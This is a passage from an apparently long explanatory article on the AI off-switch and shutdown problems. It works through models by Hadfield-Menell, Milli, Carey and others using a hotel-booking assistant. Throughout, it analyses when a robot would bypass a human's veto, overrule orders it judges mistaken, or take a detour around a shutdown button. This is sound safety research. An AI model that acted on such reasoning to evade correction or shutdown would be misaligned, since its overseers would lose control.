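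The average of that range is 10, so booking is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant couldn't ask, it would book. But 60 per cent of the range lies above zero, where the average value is 30, and 40 per cent lies below zero, where the average is −20. Laid out like the umbrella example, with each value multiplied by its probability, the choice looks like this:

| | Book | Do not book |
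|---|---|---|
| Alice would approve | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0 |
| Alice would reject | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that decides alone must choose a column, and the better one totals 10. If it defers to Alice, it gets the better entry in each row, for a total of 18 + 0 = 18. The incentive to defer is 18 − 10 = 8, which is the expected loss that Alice's veto removes. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem on free information. Alice's answer reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all anyone needs to know to choose correctly in this game.

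Neth also considers a more confident assistant, which thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 and is 90 per cent sure that Alice would want the hotel. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the assistant still asks, but expects to gain only 0.5 by doing so.

For any such evenly spread belief with average m, reaching a distance h on either side of it, the incentive works out at

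Δ = (h − |m|)² / 4h

as long as the range includes zero. When the average is positive, the chance of harm is (h − m)/2h and the average harm is (h − m)/2, and the formula multiplies them. Holding the average at 10 and widening the range gives:

| Range of possible values | Act | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −90 to 110 | 10 | 30.25 | 20.25 |

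The formula depends on the size of the average, not its sign. If the range ran from −60 to 40, the average would be −10, and an assistant acting alone would not book. If it asked, it would get 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, because Alice might want the hotel. The incentive to ask is again 8, but here asking keeps the assistant from giving up on the booking too early.

The 2017 paper plots the same relationships for bell-shaped (Gaussian) beliefs. The incentive, Δ, grows as the belief spreads out and shrinks as its average moves away from zero in either direction. The curve's height never reaches zero, so the belief never completely rules out harm or benefit. With a faultless human, Δ therefore stays positive however narrow the curve becomes.

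A positive Δ may still be too small to justify asking if asking has a downside. Suppose that interrupting Alice lowers her utility by 1. The assistant with the range from −40 to 60 should still ask, since asking gives an expected utility of 17 and booking gives 10. The more confident assistant should book without asking, since asking gives 39.5 and booking gives 40. The theorem that deferring is never the wrong move assumes that waiting has no downside.

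### A robot that is certain

Now suppose the assistant is sure that the booking is worth exactly u. There is nothing left for it to learn from Alice, and its incentive to defer depends only on how she might go wrong:

- if u is 0 or more, Δ = −(1 − π(u)) × u
- if u is negative, Δ = π(u) × u

Neither formula can be greater than zero. Alice can only make the outcome worse, by rejecting a good plan in the upper case or approving a bad one in the lower case. The June 2017 version of the preprint attaches the formulas to the opposite cases. Taken literally, that would mean Δ is never negative and a robot that is certain always defers, which contradicts the result the formulas are used to prove.

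That result is Corollary 1. For a robot certain of the utility, deferring is optimal only if H is rational, meaning that she chooses correctly every time. (The trivial exception is an action worth exactly 0, where the choice makes no difference.) Even then Δ is 0, so the robot neither gains nor loses by deferring. If the assistant is sure the hotel is worth 10 and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Alice will reject it by mistake, deferring is worth only 9.5, so it books without asking. An uncertain robot can tolerate some mistakes, and the paper's Theorem 2 gives the limit.

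Even a robot that knows H's utility function may need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in a footnote that H may know something about the world that R doesn't, and so may see that R's plan will end in disaster. This is a second way to be uncertain about U. An assistant could know Alice's tastes perfectly and still not know that builders are working in the hotel. The formula applies equally to both kinds of uncertainty, as long as the assistant's prior reflects them. If the assistant has overlooked the possibility of builders, its prior won't reflect that doubt, and it will be just as confident as an assistant that has checked.

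The corollary covers only the incentive that comes from treating H as a better judge. Designers can create other incentives, for example by rewarding shutdown directly, as in the proposal for shutdown-seeking AI.

### What changed from the 2015 model

The off-switch game differs from the shutdown problem in most of its basic assumptions:

| | Shutdown problem (2015) | Off-switch game (2017) |
|---|---|---|
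| Whose utility the agent maximises | A function that the programmers write, combining U_N and U_S | The human's own |
| Whether the agent knows it | Yes | No, it has a prior over it |
| What a press means | The agent must now follow U_S | The action would have been bad for the human |
| How the human chooses | The model gives only the probability of a press after each first action | She compares the action with shutdown |
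| What else the agent can do | Press its own button, influence its programmers, build successor agents, rewrite itself | Act without permission or switch itself off |

The programmers in the 2015 model have wishes, but those wishes affect the agent only through the functions they write. In the off-switch game, R pursues H's utility "by design", and the paper doesn't say how a designer would achieve this. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent drugs people to satisfy them, which shows what can happen when a designer tries and gets the definition wrong.

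Uncertainty on its own would not have changed much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent can usually ignore doubt about its reward function and work with the average instead, as the assistant that cannot ask Alice does when it treats a range from −40 to 60 as a flat 10. This shortcut is valid only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward. When someone who knows the answer controls the off switch, the agent can learn from that person's decision whether to use it. An agent that goes on using the average ignores that information.

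R's response also depends on what would turn it off. The coffee robot in the first section saw no difference between a person reaching for the switch and a bolt of lightning, since either would end the errand. R treats them differently because H presses the switch only when the plan is bad, whereas lightning strikes regardless of the plan. R therefore has a reason to protect itself against lightning but leave H's access to the switch alone.

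The 2015 model assigns a probability to a press but no reason for it, so a press gives no information about whether U_N was right. The 2017 model leaves out most of the options the agent had in the 2015 model. R cannot misdescribe its plan or build another machine. Its first move covers every method of preventing a press, from cutting a wire to overpowering somebody, without distinguishing between them.

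In the slides, Hadfield-Menell gives a reason for moving away from fixed goals. People give a robot an off switch because they don't yet know whether they will want to turn it off. A reward function defined over states of the world makes them decide in advance, because it ranks "task done" against "switched off" and gives the robot a reason to bring about whichever ranks higher. Hadfield-Menell concludes that almost any reward function will make this agent "either useless or dangerous".

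"The Off-Switch Game" also rejects some possible repairs. Designers could penalise a robot for switching itself off, but they would then have to list every bad action they wanted to penalise. They could instead make the robot believe that shutdown always happens at the right moment, but either the robot would be wrong about the world or the belief would be true and they would hardly need the switch.

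### The hotel in both models

The hotel example can show which of the changed assumptions produces the incentive. Suppose first that Alice presses the switch at random 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the booking. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, compared with 10 for booking outright, so the assistant should bypass her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general argument that R gains nothing by deferring if H lets the action proceed with a fixed probability p. Deferring is then worth p × U + (1 − p) × 0, which lies between U and 0. It can't exceed the larger of the two, and R can get either one for certain by acting or by switching itself off. They regard the shutdown problem as essentially analogous to this version of the game.

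Doubt about U doesn't help here, because a random press reveals nothing. An informed press doesn't help either if the assistant is already sure. Deferring has these values in the four possible combinations, while booking outright is worth 10 in every one:

| | Alice presses at random, 40% of the time | Alice presses only if the hotel is bad for her |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is certain the booking is worth 10 | 6 | 10 |
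| Assistant thinks it is worth −40 to 60 | 6 | 18 |

The robot does better by deferring than by booking only if it is unsure what the person wants and the person makes an informed choice about whether to press the off switch. The paper's first remark likewise attributes the incentive to defer to uncertainty about a person's preferences, together with the assumption that the person is good at acting on them.

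Utility indifference deals with the random press differently. Let the booking be worth 10 under U_N and shutdown be worth 0 under U_S. The correction term adds 10 to the shutdown branch, so the assistant gets 10 whether or not Alice presses the switch. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, the same as booking outright. The assistant no longer has a reason to bypass Alice, but it also has no reason to keep her involved, so it would disable the switch if it gained even 0.01 by doing so. The uncertain assistant facing an informed Alice would give up any amount of utility below 8 to keep the switch working, because 18 minus that amount would still be more than 10.

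The two approaches also differ if Alice's press is informed in both. Suppose U_N happens to measure exactly what she wants, and the assistant is unsure only how the stay will turn out. The indifferent assistant values deferring at 30, which is what it expects *if she doesn't press*, so it defers, as the uncertain assistant does. But Alice can expect only 18 from deferring. The indifferent assistant's value is higher because the correction makes a rejection worth as much to it as an approval.

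The assistant's score would go up if Alice became harder to please. If she turned down every stay worth less than 50, the ones she accepted would average 55, and the assistant would value deferring at 55. But Alice would accept only one time in ten, so her expected utility would be only 5.5. Soares and colleagues called this failure managing the news, though here it involves a hotel instead of a coin toss. In the off-switch game, R scores a rejection as 0, just as Alice does, so making her fussier would lower R's expected utility from 18 to 5.5.

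### The Berkeley account of the 2015 result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the 2015 result as indifference at best, and they call the ties in their own random-press game analogous to it. In that game, deferring ties with another move if H is certain to press or certain not to, or if U is 0.

The analogy holds only at U = 0, where carrying on and shutting down are worth the same. The correction term is designed to create that equality. It is undefined when the button is certain to be pressed or certain not to be.

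"At best" makes the 2015 finding sound too final, because Soares and colleagues didn't prove that no method could do better than indifference. The summary also omits that an indifferent agent obeys the button, and strictly prefers to leave it alone if tampering has even a slight downside and no other advantage.

The summary also omits the more serious failures: the machines that don't stop and the incentive to manage the news. Neither can occur in the random-press version of the off-switch game, which is supposed to represent the shutdown problem, because R has no successor agents to build and a press is unrelated to anything else that happens.

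Later in the paper, the Berkeley researchers say Soares and colleagues showed that one way to create corrigible agents is to make them indifferent to shutdown. By "corrigible" they mean that an agent allows people to switch it off. The 2015 definition requires much more, and Soares and colleagues did not count an indifferent agent as corrigible under it. Hadfield-Menell is closer to the original in his slides, where he quotes all four parts of the definition and objects that indifference gives no way to create an incentive to preserve the ability to shut down.

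### The price of too much uncertainty

Section 5 of the 2017 paper explains why designers shouldn't make a robot as uncertain as possible, even if uncertainty makes it defer. A robot with no idea what H wants has a strong reason to ask permission but doesn't know which actions to propose.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a designer who builds a robot for customers they have never met. Market research shows how much customers in general value the action, and each customer also gives the robot a noisy signal of their own preference. The designer can make the robot more uncertain than it should be by programming it to treat these signals as less reliable than they are.

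For example, suppose an assistant is choosing between two hotels for Alice, who would value one at 20 and the other at −20. The assistant starts with no idea which is which, but Alice has given a hint that points to the right hotel 80 per cent of the time. The assistant can propose one hotel, and Alice always answers correctly.

| How often the assistant thinks the hint is right | Its incentive to defer, Δ | What Alice can expect if it defers |
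|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 16 |
| 80% (correct) | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |

An assistant with the correct belief proposes the hotel that the hint points to. Alice accepts 80 per cent of the time, so asking her is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. Booking without asking would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12, so Δ, the assistant's incentive to defer, is 4. An assistant that thinks the hint is worthless might as well choose at random. It values booking without asking at 0 and asking at 10, so Δ rises to 10. But Alice now gets a suitable proposal only half the time, and her expected utility falls from 16 to 10.

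The overconfident assistant in the top row makes good proposals but sees no benefit in asking. Alice can expect 12 if it books outright. If it thinks she might reject a good hotel by mistake, it will strictly prefer to book without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a version of the game in which the customer's preferences and the noise in the robot's signal about them were both Gaussian. The robot's incentive to wait kept rising as they made it less certain. The robot was most useful to the customer when it was as uncertain as a reasoner who had updated correctly on the signal. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful.

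The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. In the hotel example, if there were ten hotels and only one suited Alice, an assistant that ignored her hint would find it one time in ten. She could then expect 2, compared with the 16 she would still get from an assistant that used the hint. The researchers infer that as AI systems' decisions become more complex, giving them an incentive to accept oversight will probably become harder.

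"The Off-Switch Game" also describes its results as evidence that systems which let people turn them off will probably be less valuable. This claim is stronger than the calculation supports. As the middle row of the table shows, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty is accurate, and it still has an incentive to defer at that point. Designers have to sacrifice usefulness only when they want a stronger incentive than accurate uncertainty provides.

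"The Off-Switch Game" therefore advises designers to represent a robot's uncertainty accurately, since overconfidence makes the robot hard to correct and underconfidence makes it ineffective. This is simple in the model, because the designer knows the true distribution of customers and the true amount of noise. Outside the model, a designer would have to estimate both. The calculation also assumes that H is the robot's only source of information about U. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

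## What happens when the human makes mistakes

If H never makes mistakes, R never loses by deferring to H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop that assumption in their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They consider it irresponsible to give the toddler a prominent off switch. The car's task is already clear, and a toddler who presses the switch has probably not spotted a fault in the driving. Even if there were a fault, the toddler could hardly understand it or respond sensibly. The example depends on the toddler's limited judgement, and the researchers add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

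### A human who errs less when more is at stake

To model mistakes, they use a *noisily rational* human, who usually chooses the better option and errs less often when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how error-prone she is, in the same units as utility. If β is 5, she wrongly rejects a hotel worth 5 about 27 per cent of the time, one worth 10 about 12 per cent and one worth 20 about 2 per cent. She wrongly approves hotels worth −5, −10 and −20 at the same rates. Her chance of error approaches zero as β approaches 0, and 50 per cent as β grows without limit.

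Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper gives the incentive to defer when R's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

The first term is what R gains because H's decision depends on U. Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly H becomes more willing to allow the action as the action gets better. E[π′] is the average of that slope over R's belief, and σ² is the variance of that belief, which measures R's uncertainty.

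The second term is what R would lose if H's decisions had nothing to do with U. C is the event that H *corrects* R, that is, overrules what R would have done alone. If μ is positive, R would have acted, so a correction means H switches it off. If μ is negative, R would have switched itself off, so a correction means H lets it act. A correction made at random would lower R's payoff by |μ| on average.

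The formula follows from a standard property of bell curves: E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] for a smooth function f. With f = π, deferring is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, R's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a press. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and μE[π] already equals −|μ| Pr(C). The paper's proof sketch swaps these two cases, but the theorem is correct.

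We can check the formula using a human who never makes mistakes. Let μ be 1 and σ be 2. H's policy jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so all its slope is there, and E[π′] is the height of R's bell curve at zero, which is 0.176. The first term is 4 × 0.176 = 0.704. H corrects R exactly when the action is harmful, which has probability 0.309. So Δ is 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.40. Calculating Δ directly gives the same result, since deferring to H is worth 1.396 and acting is worth 1.

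With the same belief and a more error-prone human, the formula gives:

| β | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\| Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (faultless) | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 0.441 | −0.208 |
| No limit (coin toss) | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 |

The incentive disappears at exactly β = 2. For any bell-shaped belief, the limit is

β = σ² / (2|μ|).

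At that value, and with μ positive, H is as likely to stop an action worth +u by mistake as to stop one worth −u correctly, whatever the size of u, so the benefit and harm of her vetoes cancel. If σ were 0.5 instead of 2, the limit would fall from 2 to 0.125, and R would defer only to someone who judged an action worth 1 correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The car with the toddler is in this position because it has little doubt about its task and its passenger has a very large β.

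Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same boundary. Beyond it, R does what it would have done without H: it acts if μ is positive and switches itself off without asking if μ is negative. An error-prone human can therefore make R useless as well as hard to stop. If μ is 0, R expects acting and switching off to be equally good, so it defers to H as long as her choices are even slightly better than chance.

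Theorem 2 also shows that R defers only if E[π′] is positive, meaning that H is on average less likely to press the switch as the action improves. For a noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)] divided by β. When H nearly always presses the switch or nearly always lets R proceed, π(1 − π) is close to zero and R learns little from her decision.

### How many mistakes the hotel assistant can tolerate

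Noisily rational people make few costly mistakes. Some real errors do not depend on the stakes, as when Alice taps the wrong button on her phone. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε whatever the hotel is worth to her. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60, so asking a faultless Alice is worth 18 and asking someone who always answers wrongly is worth −8. Asking the real Alice is worth

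18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε.

Booking outright is worth 10, so the assistant asks only if ε is below 8/26, or about 31 per cent. Few people choose the wrong hotel that often, so the margin is wide.

Now suppose the assistant learns something that rules out the worst values, leaving a range from −10 to 60. Booking is now worth 25 and asking a faultless Alice is worth about 25.7. The limit on ε falls to about 2.7 per cent. For the assistant that started out 90 per cent sure that Alice wanted the hotel, it is lower still:

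| Range of possible values | Book | Ask a faultless Alice | Highest error rate at which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 60 | 25 | 25.7 | 2.7% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

If Alice is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the assistant would ask her in the first case and bypass her in the other two, where it has less to learn from her. A limit on human error therefore can't be set just once, because it shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident.

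### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) say in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that bell-shaped beliefs and noisily rational humans are often unnatural assumptions. They let R's belief take any shape and let H's mistakes depend on whether the action is good or bad. Game theory assumes rational players, so they represent a mistaken H as a rational player with the opposite preferences. This works because H has only two options, so the wrong one is the one her opposite would prefer.

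R's decision then depends on five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good
- G, the average benefit of a good action
- L, the average harm of a bad one
- ε₊, the probability that H wrongly stops a good action
- ε₋, the probability that H wrongly allows a bad one

Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Deferring is worth p(1 − ε₊)G − (1 − p)ε₋L, since good actions go ahead unless H errs and bad ones go ahead only if she does. Theorem 9, as printed, has the probability that H *correctly* stops a bad action where ε₋ belongs, but the proof beneath it has the right term. Acting beats deferring when

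pε₊G > (1 − p)(1 − ε₋)L.

The left side is the good that H would prevent by mistake, and the right side is the harm that she would prevent by choosing correctly. In the original hotel example, pG is 18 and (1 − p)L is 8, so the assistant bypasses Alice when 18ε₊ is greater than 8(1 − ε₋). If the error rates are equal, the limit is again 31 per cent. If Alice never approves a bad hotel but sometimes rejects a good one, the limit rises to 44 per cent.

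If her only mistakes are approvals of bad hotels, asking her is never worth less than booking outright, however often she makes them. If she approves everything, the two are worth exactly the same. The assistant may then leave its switch alone, but the switch protects no one because she never uses it. An incentive to defer makes a robot safer only to the extent that the person notices when something is wrong.

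The five numbers are enough only if H is as likely to misjudge a slightly good action as an excellent one, and a slightly bad action as a terrible one. Wängberg and colleagues therefore claim too much when they present their result as covering arbitrary patterns of error. Suppose Alice rejects every hotel worth less than 30 to her, which rules out all the bad hotels and half the good ones. Calculated from the five numbers, asking is worth 0.5 × 18 = 9, so the assistant should book outright, which is worth 10. But the good hotels she rejects are the least valuable ones. The hotels she accepts are worth 45 on average, and there is a 30 per cent chance of such a hotel, so asking is actually worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5. The general expression in the Berkeley paper, E[π(U)U], gives the correct figure.

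Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call a human who minimises her own utility "counterintuitive" and object that the robot in this version never learns her preferences. In their own model, the human first compares options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot infers her tastes from these comparisons, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the old one or ask. They prove that the robot can defer to an error-prone human only if it has some uncertainty.

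Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations, in each of which the robot learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its single most likely estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. It had good reason to be unsure, but its learning method did not track uncertainty, so it behaved as if it were certain. The researchers infer that designers should avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

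In these models, a single robot has less reason to defer as the human's error rate rises. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) found in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* that this need not hold with two robots. Each robot could either act or ask for supervision from a human who chose rationally with a fixed probability. The robots were unsure whether each had one best action whatever the other did, or whether their best actions depended on each other's choices, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some combinations of beliefs, a robot became more likely to ask for supervision as the human became less reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and say such effects are difficult to predict.

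### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In the off-switch game, the human makes only one decision. If she gave many orders, they would reveal more about what she wants, and the robot could use the earlier ones to judge whether the latest is a mistake.

Suppose Alice travels often, and on each trip she orders either a quiet room or one with a sea view. She always prefers the quiet room but orders it only 80 per cent of the time. An assistant that obeys every order gives her the room she prefers on 80 per cent of trips. A second assistant knows her error rate but starts with no idea which room she prefers. If eight of her first ten orders are for quiet rooms, the odds that she prefers quiet are about 4,000 to 1. When she orders a sea view on the eleventh trip, the odds fall to about 1,000 to 1, and the assistant books a quiet room anyway. It will now give her the room she prefers almost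 every time, but only by disobeying her when she orders a sea view.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed the general case in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In each round, the human sees a set of actions and orders one of them, and the robot carries out either that action or a different one. An action's value depends on its features, such as a room's price or noise level, and on the weight the human gives each one. The human knows these weights, and the robot tries to infer them from her orders.

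Their first theorem is about a robot that updates correctly on every order and then chooses the action with the highest expected value. In every round, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys blindly. This is because following the order is always one of its options, so it chooses something else only when it expects a better result. A further theorem shows that the best robot obeys blindly if and only if the human always gives the best order. If the human makes mistakes, the robot must sometimes disobey to do better than she does. In the long run, a robot that learns the weights obeys only the orders that are right.

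The researchers simulated this with ten actions, ten features and a noisily rational human with β = 2, drawing the weights and features at random. Their robot used a *maximum likelihood estimate*, the weights that made the human's orders so far most probable. It earned more than a robot that always obeyed and approached the highest possible reward, while obeying less and less. When the human made more mistakes, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more by acting on its own judgement, because it had more mistakes to correct.

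Milli and colleagues found two reasons to prefer this simple estimate to full Bayesian updating. First, if any robot that infers the weights would obey the first order, the robot using the simple estimate will too, as long as its designers limit how large the estimated weights can be. Second, its choices stay the same if the designers get β wrong, because changing β scales all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The fully Bayesian robot's choices may change, because β determines how far the orders can outweigh its prior. So although the Bayesian robot is best when its model is right, it may be a poor choice when the designers are unsure of the model.

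### Missing and surplus features

The theorem also assumes that the robot knows which features could matter. Suppose Alice ordered the room with the sea view on her eleventh trip because she had broken her ankle and it was the only room on the ground floor. An assistant that considers only noise and views cannot represent this reason. It treats her sensible order as a mistake, and the more it has learned about her usual tastes, the more confidently it overrules her.

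The assistant may even reject Alice's first order. Suppose it compares three hotels by price and distance from the station, and one is exactly halfway between the other two on both measures. No weighting of price and distance makes that hotel the single best. If Alice orders it because it has a lift, the assistant will book one of the others.

In the simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have and sometimes earned less reward than a blindly obedient robot, a loss called "rebellion regret". A robot with extra features that made no difference to the human obeyed more than one with the right set, and still reached the highest possible reward. Extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it is slower to conclude that the human has made a mistake.

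Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also give the robot a way to test whether some are missing. However, a larger model requires people to provide more information before the robot becomes useful, as Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Filan (2021).

### Two readings of a robot that overrules people

On one reading, a robot that overrules a mistaken person is doing what that person would want. The toddler's parents, for example, do not want the car to stop in the middle of the road. Milli and colleagues write that a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that even a competent adult who has been busy with something else and suddenly has to drive may do worse than the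 car's best guess. In all these models, a robot with accurate beliefs overrules people only when doing so makes them better off in expectation, by their own standards.

On the other reading, this is the failure the switch was meant to guard against. People want an off switch because the robot's judgement may be wrong, but the formulas let R bypass the switch based on that judgement. R estimates both how good its plan is and how reliable H is. If it overrates the plan, it will mistake a correct veto for a human error. *The Veto Variable* therefore argues against blind obedience only when the agent has a good model.

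Filan asked whether a robot could tell if a person whose choices make no sense is irrational or knows something the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell replied that in some cases it could not tell from behaviour alone. The same actions fit a person pursuing an unfamiliar goal well or a familiar goal badly. To choose between those explanations, the robot needs a further assumption about what is good for the person, and its designers may get that assumption wrong.

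The hotel example shows how unequal the two risks can be when the assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and 60 and Alice errs 5 per cent of the time. If the assistant is right, booking without asking gains about 0.6. If it was wrong to rule out the worst values, and the true range is still −40 to 60, booking without asking lowers Alice's expected value from 16.7 to 10, a loss of 6.7. A designer who thinks the chance of that mistake is more than about 8 per cent should want the assistant to ask.

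Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that a robot should calculate when to defer if its designers have identified the relevant features well. If they have not, or are unsure, it should simply defer, at least for a long initial period. Milli and colleagues also hope that robots will eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but say that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

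Their results support ignoring an occasional order more strongly than they support disabling a switch. When a robot in their game disobeys, the human still gives another order in the next round, and the robot can learn from it. When R bypasses H in the off-switch game, H has no further move, so H cannot correct any mistake R has made about the plan or about H.

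## What happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain, but its uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Suppose builders are working in the hotel, so a stay would be worth −30 to Alice, but the assistant believes the booking is worth between 5 and 60. That range is wide, but every value in it is positive, so the assistant's incentive to defer is zero. An assistant that puts the value between −5 and 5 is much less uncertain, yet its incentive to defer is 1.25.

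The assistant that expects between 5 and 60 has a *misspecified model*. Its prior, its reward function or its picture of the human excludes or distorts the truth, so evidence does not correct it. Alice's protests don't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and a possibility that starts at zero stays there. If the assistant allows for human error, it will attribute her veto to a mistake. It calculates that her veto can only stop good bookings, so it expects to do better by never giving her the chance to veto.

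### A reward function with the wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) is the best-known paper on this problem. Ryan Carey wrote it with MIRI's support while he was an assistant research fellow there, and MIRI announced it as a response to "The Off-Switch Game". The paper sets out a series of small games in which a human gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them.

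The robot can do a safe task, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one. The value of the risky task is 2 − 52θ, where θ is a number that only the human knows, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The programmers give the robot this formula in 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, they make a sign error and give it 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot has the correct prior over θ but doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong.

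| | Safe task | Risky task, true value | Risky task, with the sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot expects 28 from the risky task on average. It values that task at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and the safe task at 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it choose the safe task. If it learned the truth, that θ is 1, its estimate would rise from 28 to 54, although the task is actually worth −50 to the human. To the robot, neither value of θ explains an order to do the safe task. Carey's robots expect the human to choose at random less than 1 per cent of the time, so the faulty one treats the order as one of those random choices.

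The sign error does damage only when θ is 1, which happens in 5 per cent of games. The human loses 50 in each of those games, which lowers her expected value by 2.5. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other game, her expected value would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so she would be better off leaving the robot switched off, whatever orders she plans to give.

Carey then puts a shutdown button partway through the risky task and gives shutdown a value of 0. The robot still decides whether to obey. The faulty robot estimates that continuing is worth at least 2, so it carries on, and the game keeps its negative value. Its behavior violates the first of the five desiderata from 2015, that the agent should have an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button.

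How bad this is for the human depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the human gives the best orders, the game is worth 1.5 − 25.5q, where q is the chance of a sign error, so it is worth playing only if q is below about 6 per cent. But a robot with a sign error ignores the order however small q is, because it assigns no probability to having the error.

### Forcing the robot to obey

The obvious repair is to hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, and let it decide everything else. The human can then order the safe task, and order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. A correct robot does the safe task and earns 1. A faulty robot starts the risky task and earns 0 because she shuts it down. The game is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

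The faulty robot knows about the hard-coding and still starts the risky task, because it does not foresee the shutdown order. Under its model, no sensible person would stop that task, so it expects a shutdown only by accident. Carey then adds a detour that leads to the same reward without passing the button. The detour carries no penalty and rules out an accidental shutdown, so the faulty robot takes it. The human again loses 50 in 5 per cent of games. Carey counts this as a violation of the second desideratum, that the robot not prevent a button press, and of the fourth, on successor agents. In his reading, a detour can represent a robot removing the parts of itself that would carry out a shutdown.

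Designers could try to get the faulty robot to shut down by rewarding it for doing so. Carey sets the reward at 100. The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the correct one, since no task offers nearly as large a reward. The human places no value on shutdown, so the game is worth 0 to her. The reward also violates the third desideratum, that the agent should have no incentive to press its own button.

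A smaller reward would not fix this. The faulty robot expects 28 from the detour, so it needs a reward of at least 28 to come back. The correct robot never earns more than 2, so it will shut itself down for any reward above that. The 2015 model had one agent and a narrow range of safe rewards, but here no single reward is safe for both robots because their beliefs differ.

Utility indifference sets a separate reward for each robot. In Carey's version, a robot that shuts down receives whatever it would have expected from carrying on, calculated once it has reached the button. If the faulty robot would lose 0.01 by taking the detour, it goes to the button and lets the human stop it, and the game is worth 0.9 again. But Carey thinks a small gain from the detour is just as realistic, for example because the robot can put the button's materials or computing resources to another use. If the faulty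 robot would gain 0.01, it takes the detour and the game has a negative value for the human.

| Game | What the faulty robot does | Value to the human | Desideratum violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | Risky task | Negative | |
| Button it may ignore | Ignores the order | Negative | 1 |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 | |
| Hard-coded, with a free detour | Takes the detour | Negative | 2 and 4 |
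| The same, with 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the correct robot | 0 | 3 |
| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 | |
| Indifference, detour gains 0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative | 2 and 4 |

Carey calls this a "very naive" form of indifference. A more careful form would give the robot a reward exactly equal to what it could get by avoiding shutdown altogether, and keep adjusting that reward. The robot would then often have no preferred action, so the theory would not determine what it does. An added rule could let the human break ties. But the robot would be indifferent wherever it could affect its chance of being shut down, so it would defer to the human in all those situations and lose the autonomy that made it worth building. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

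### Why the earlier theorems do not apply

This is consistent with the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which, like the similar one by Milli and colleagues, assumes that the robot updates to the correct belief about what the human wants. A robot with a wrong reward function does not reach that belief, and further orders would not bring it any closer. Carey says that a wrong prior would produce the same failures with only trivial changes to the games, and that a badly chosen discount rate, which sets how much weight the robot gives to later rewards, would cause related ones.

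An adviser on later work in this area objected that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. This is true of priors, reward functions and shutdown buttons. But Carey's case rests on the fact that people need the button when everything else has failed, including the robot's willingness to listen. In the off-switch game, the robot respects the switch because of the same beliefs that might be faulty, so an error in those beliefs can lead it both to choose a bad plan and to disregard the switch.

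### A test for missing features

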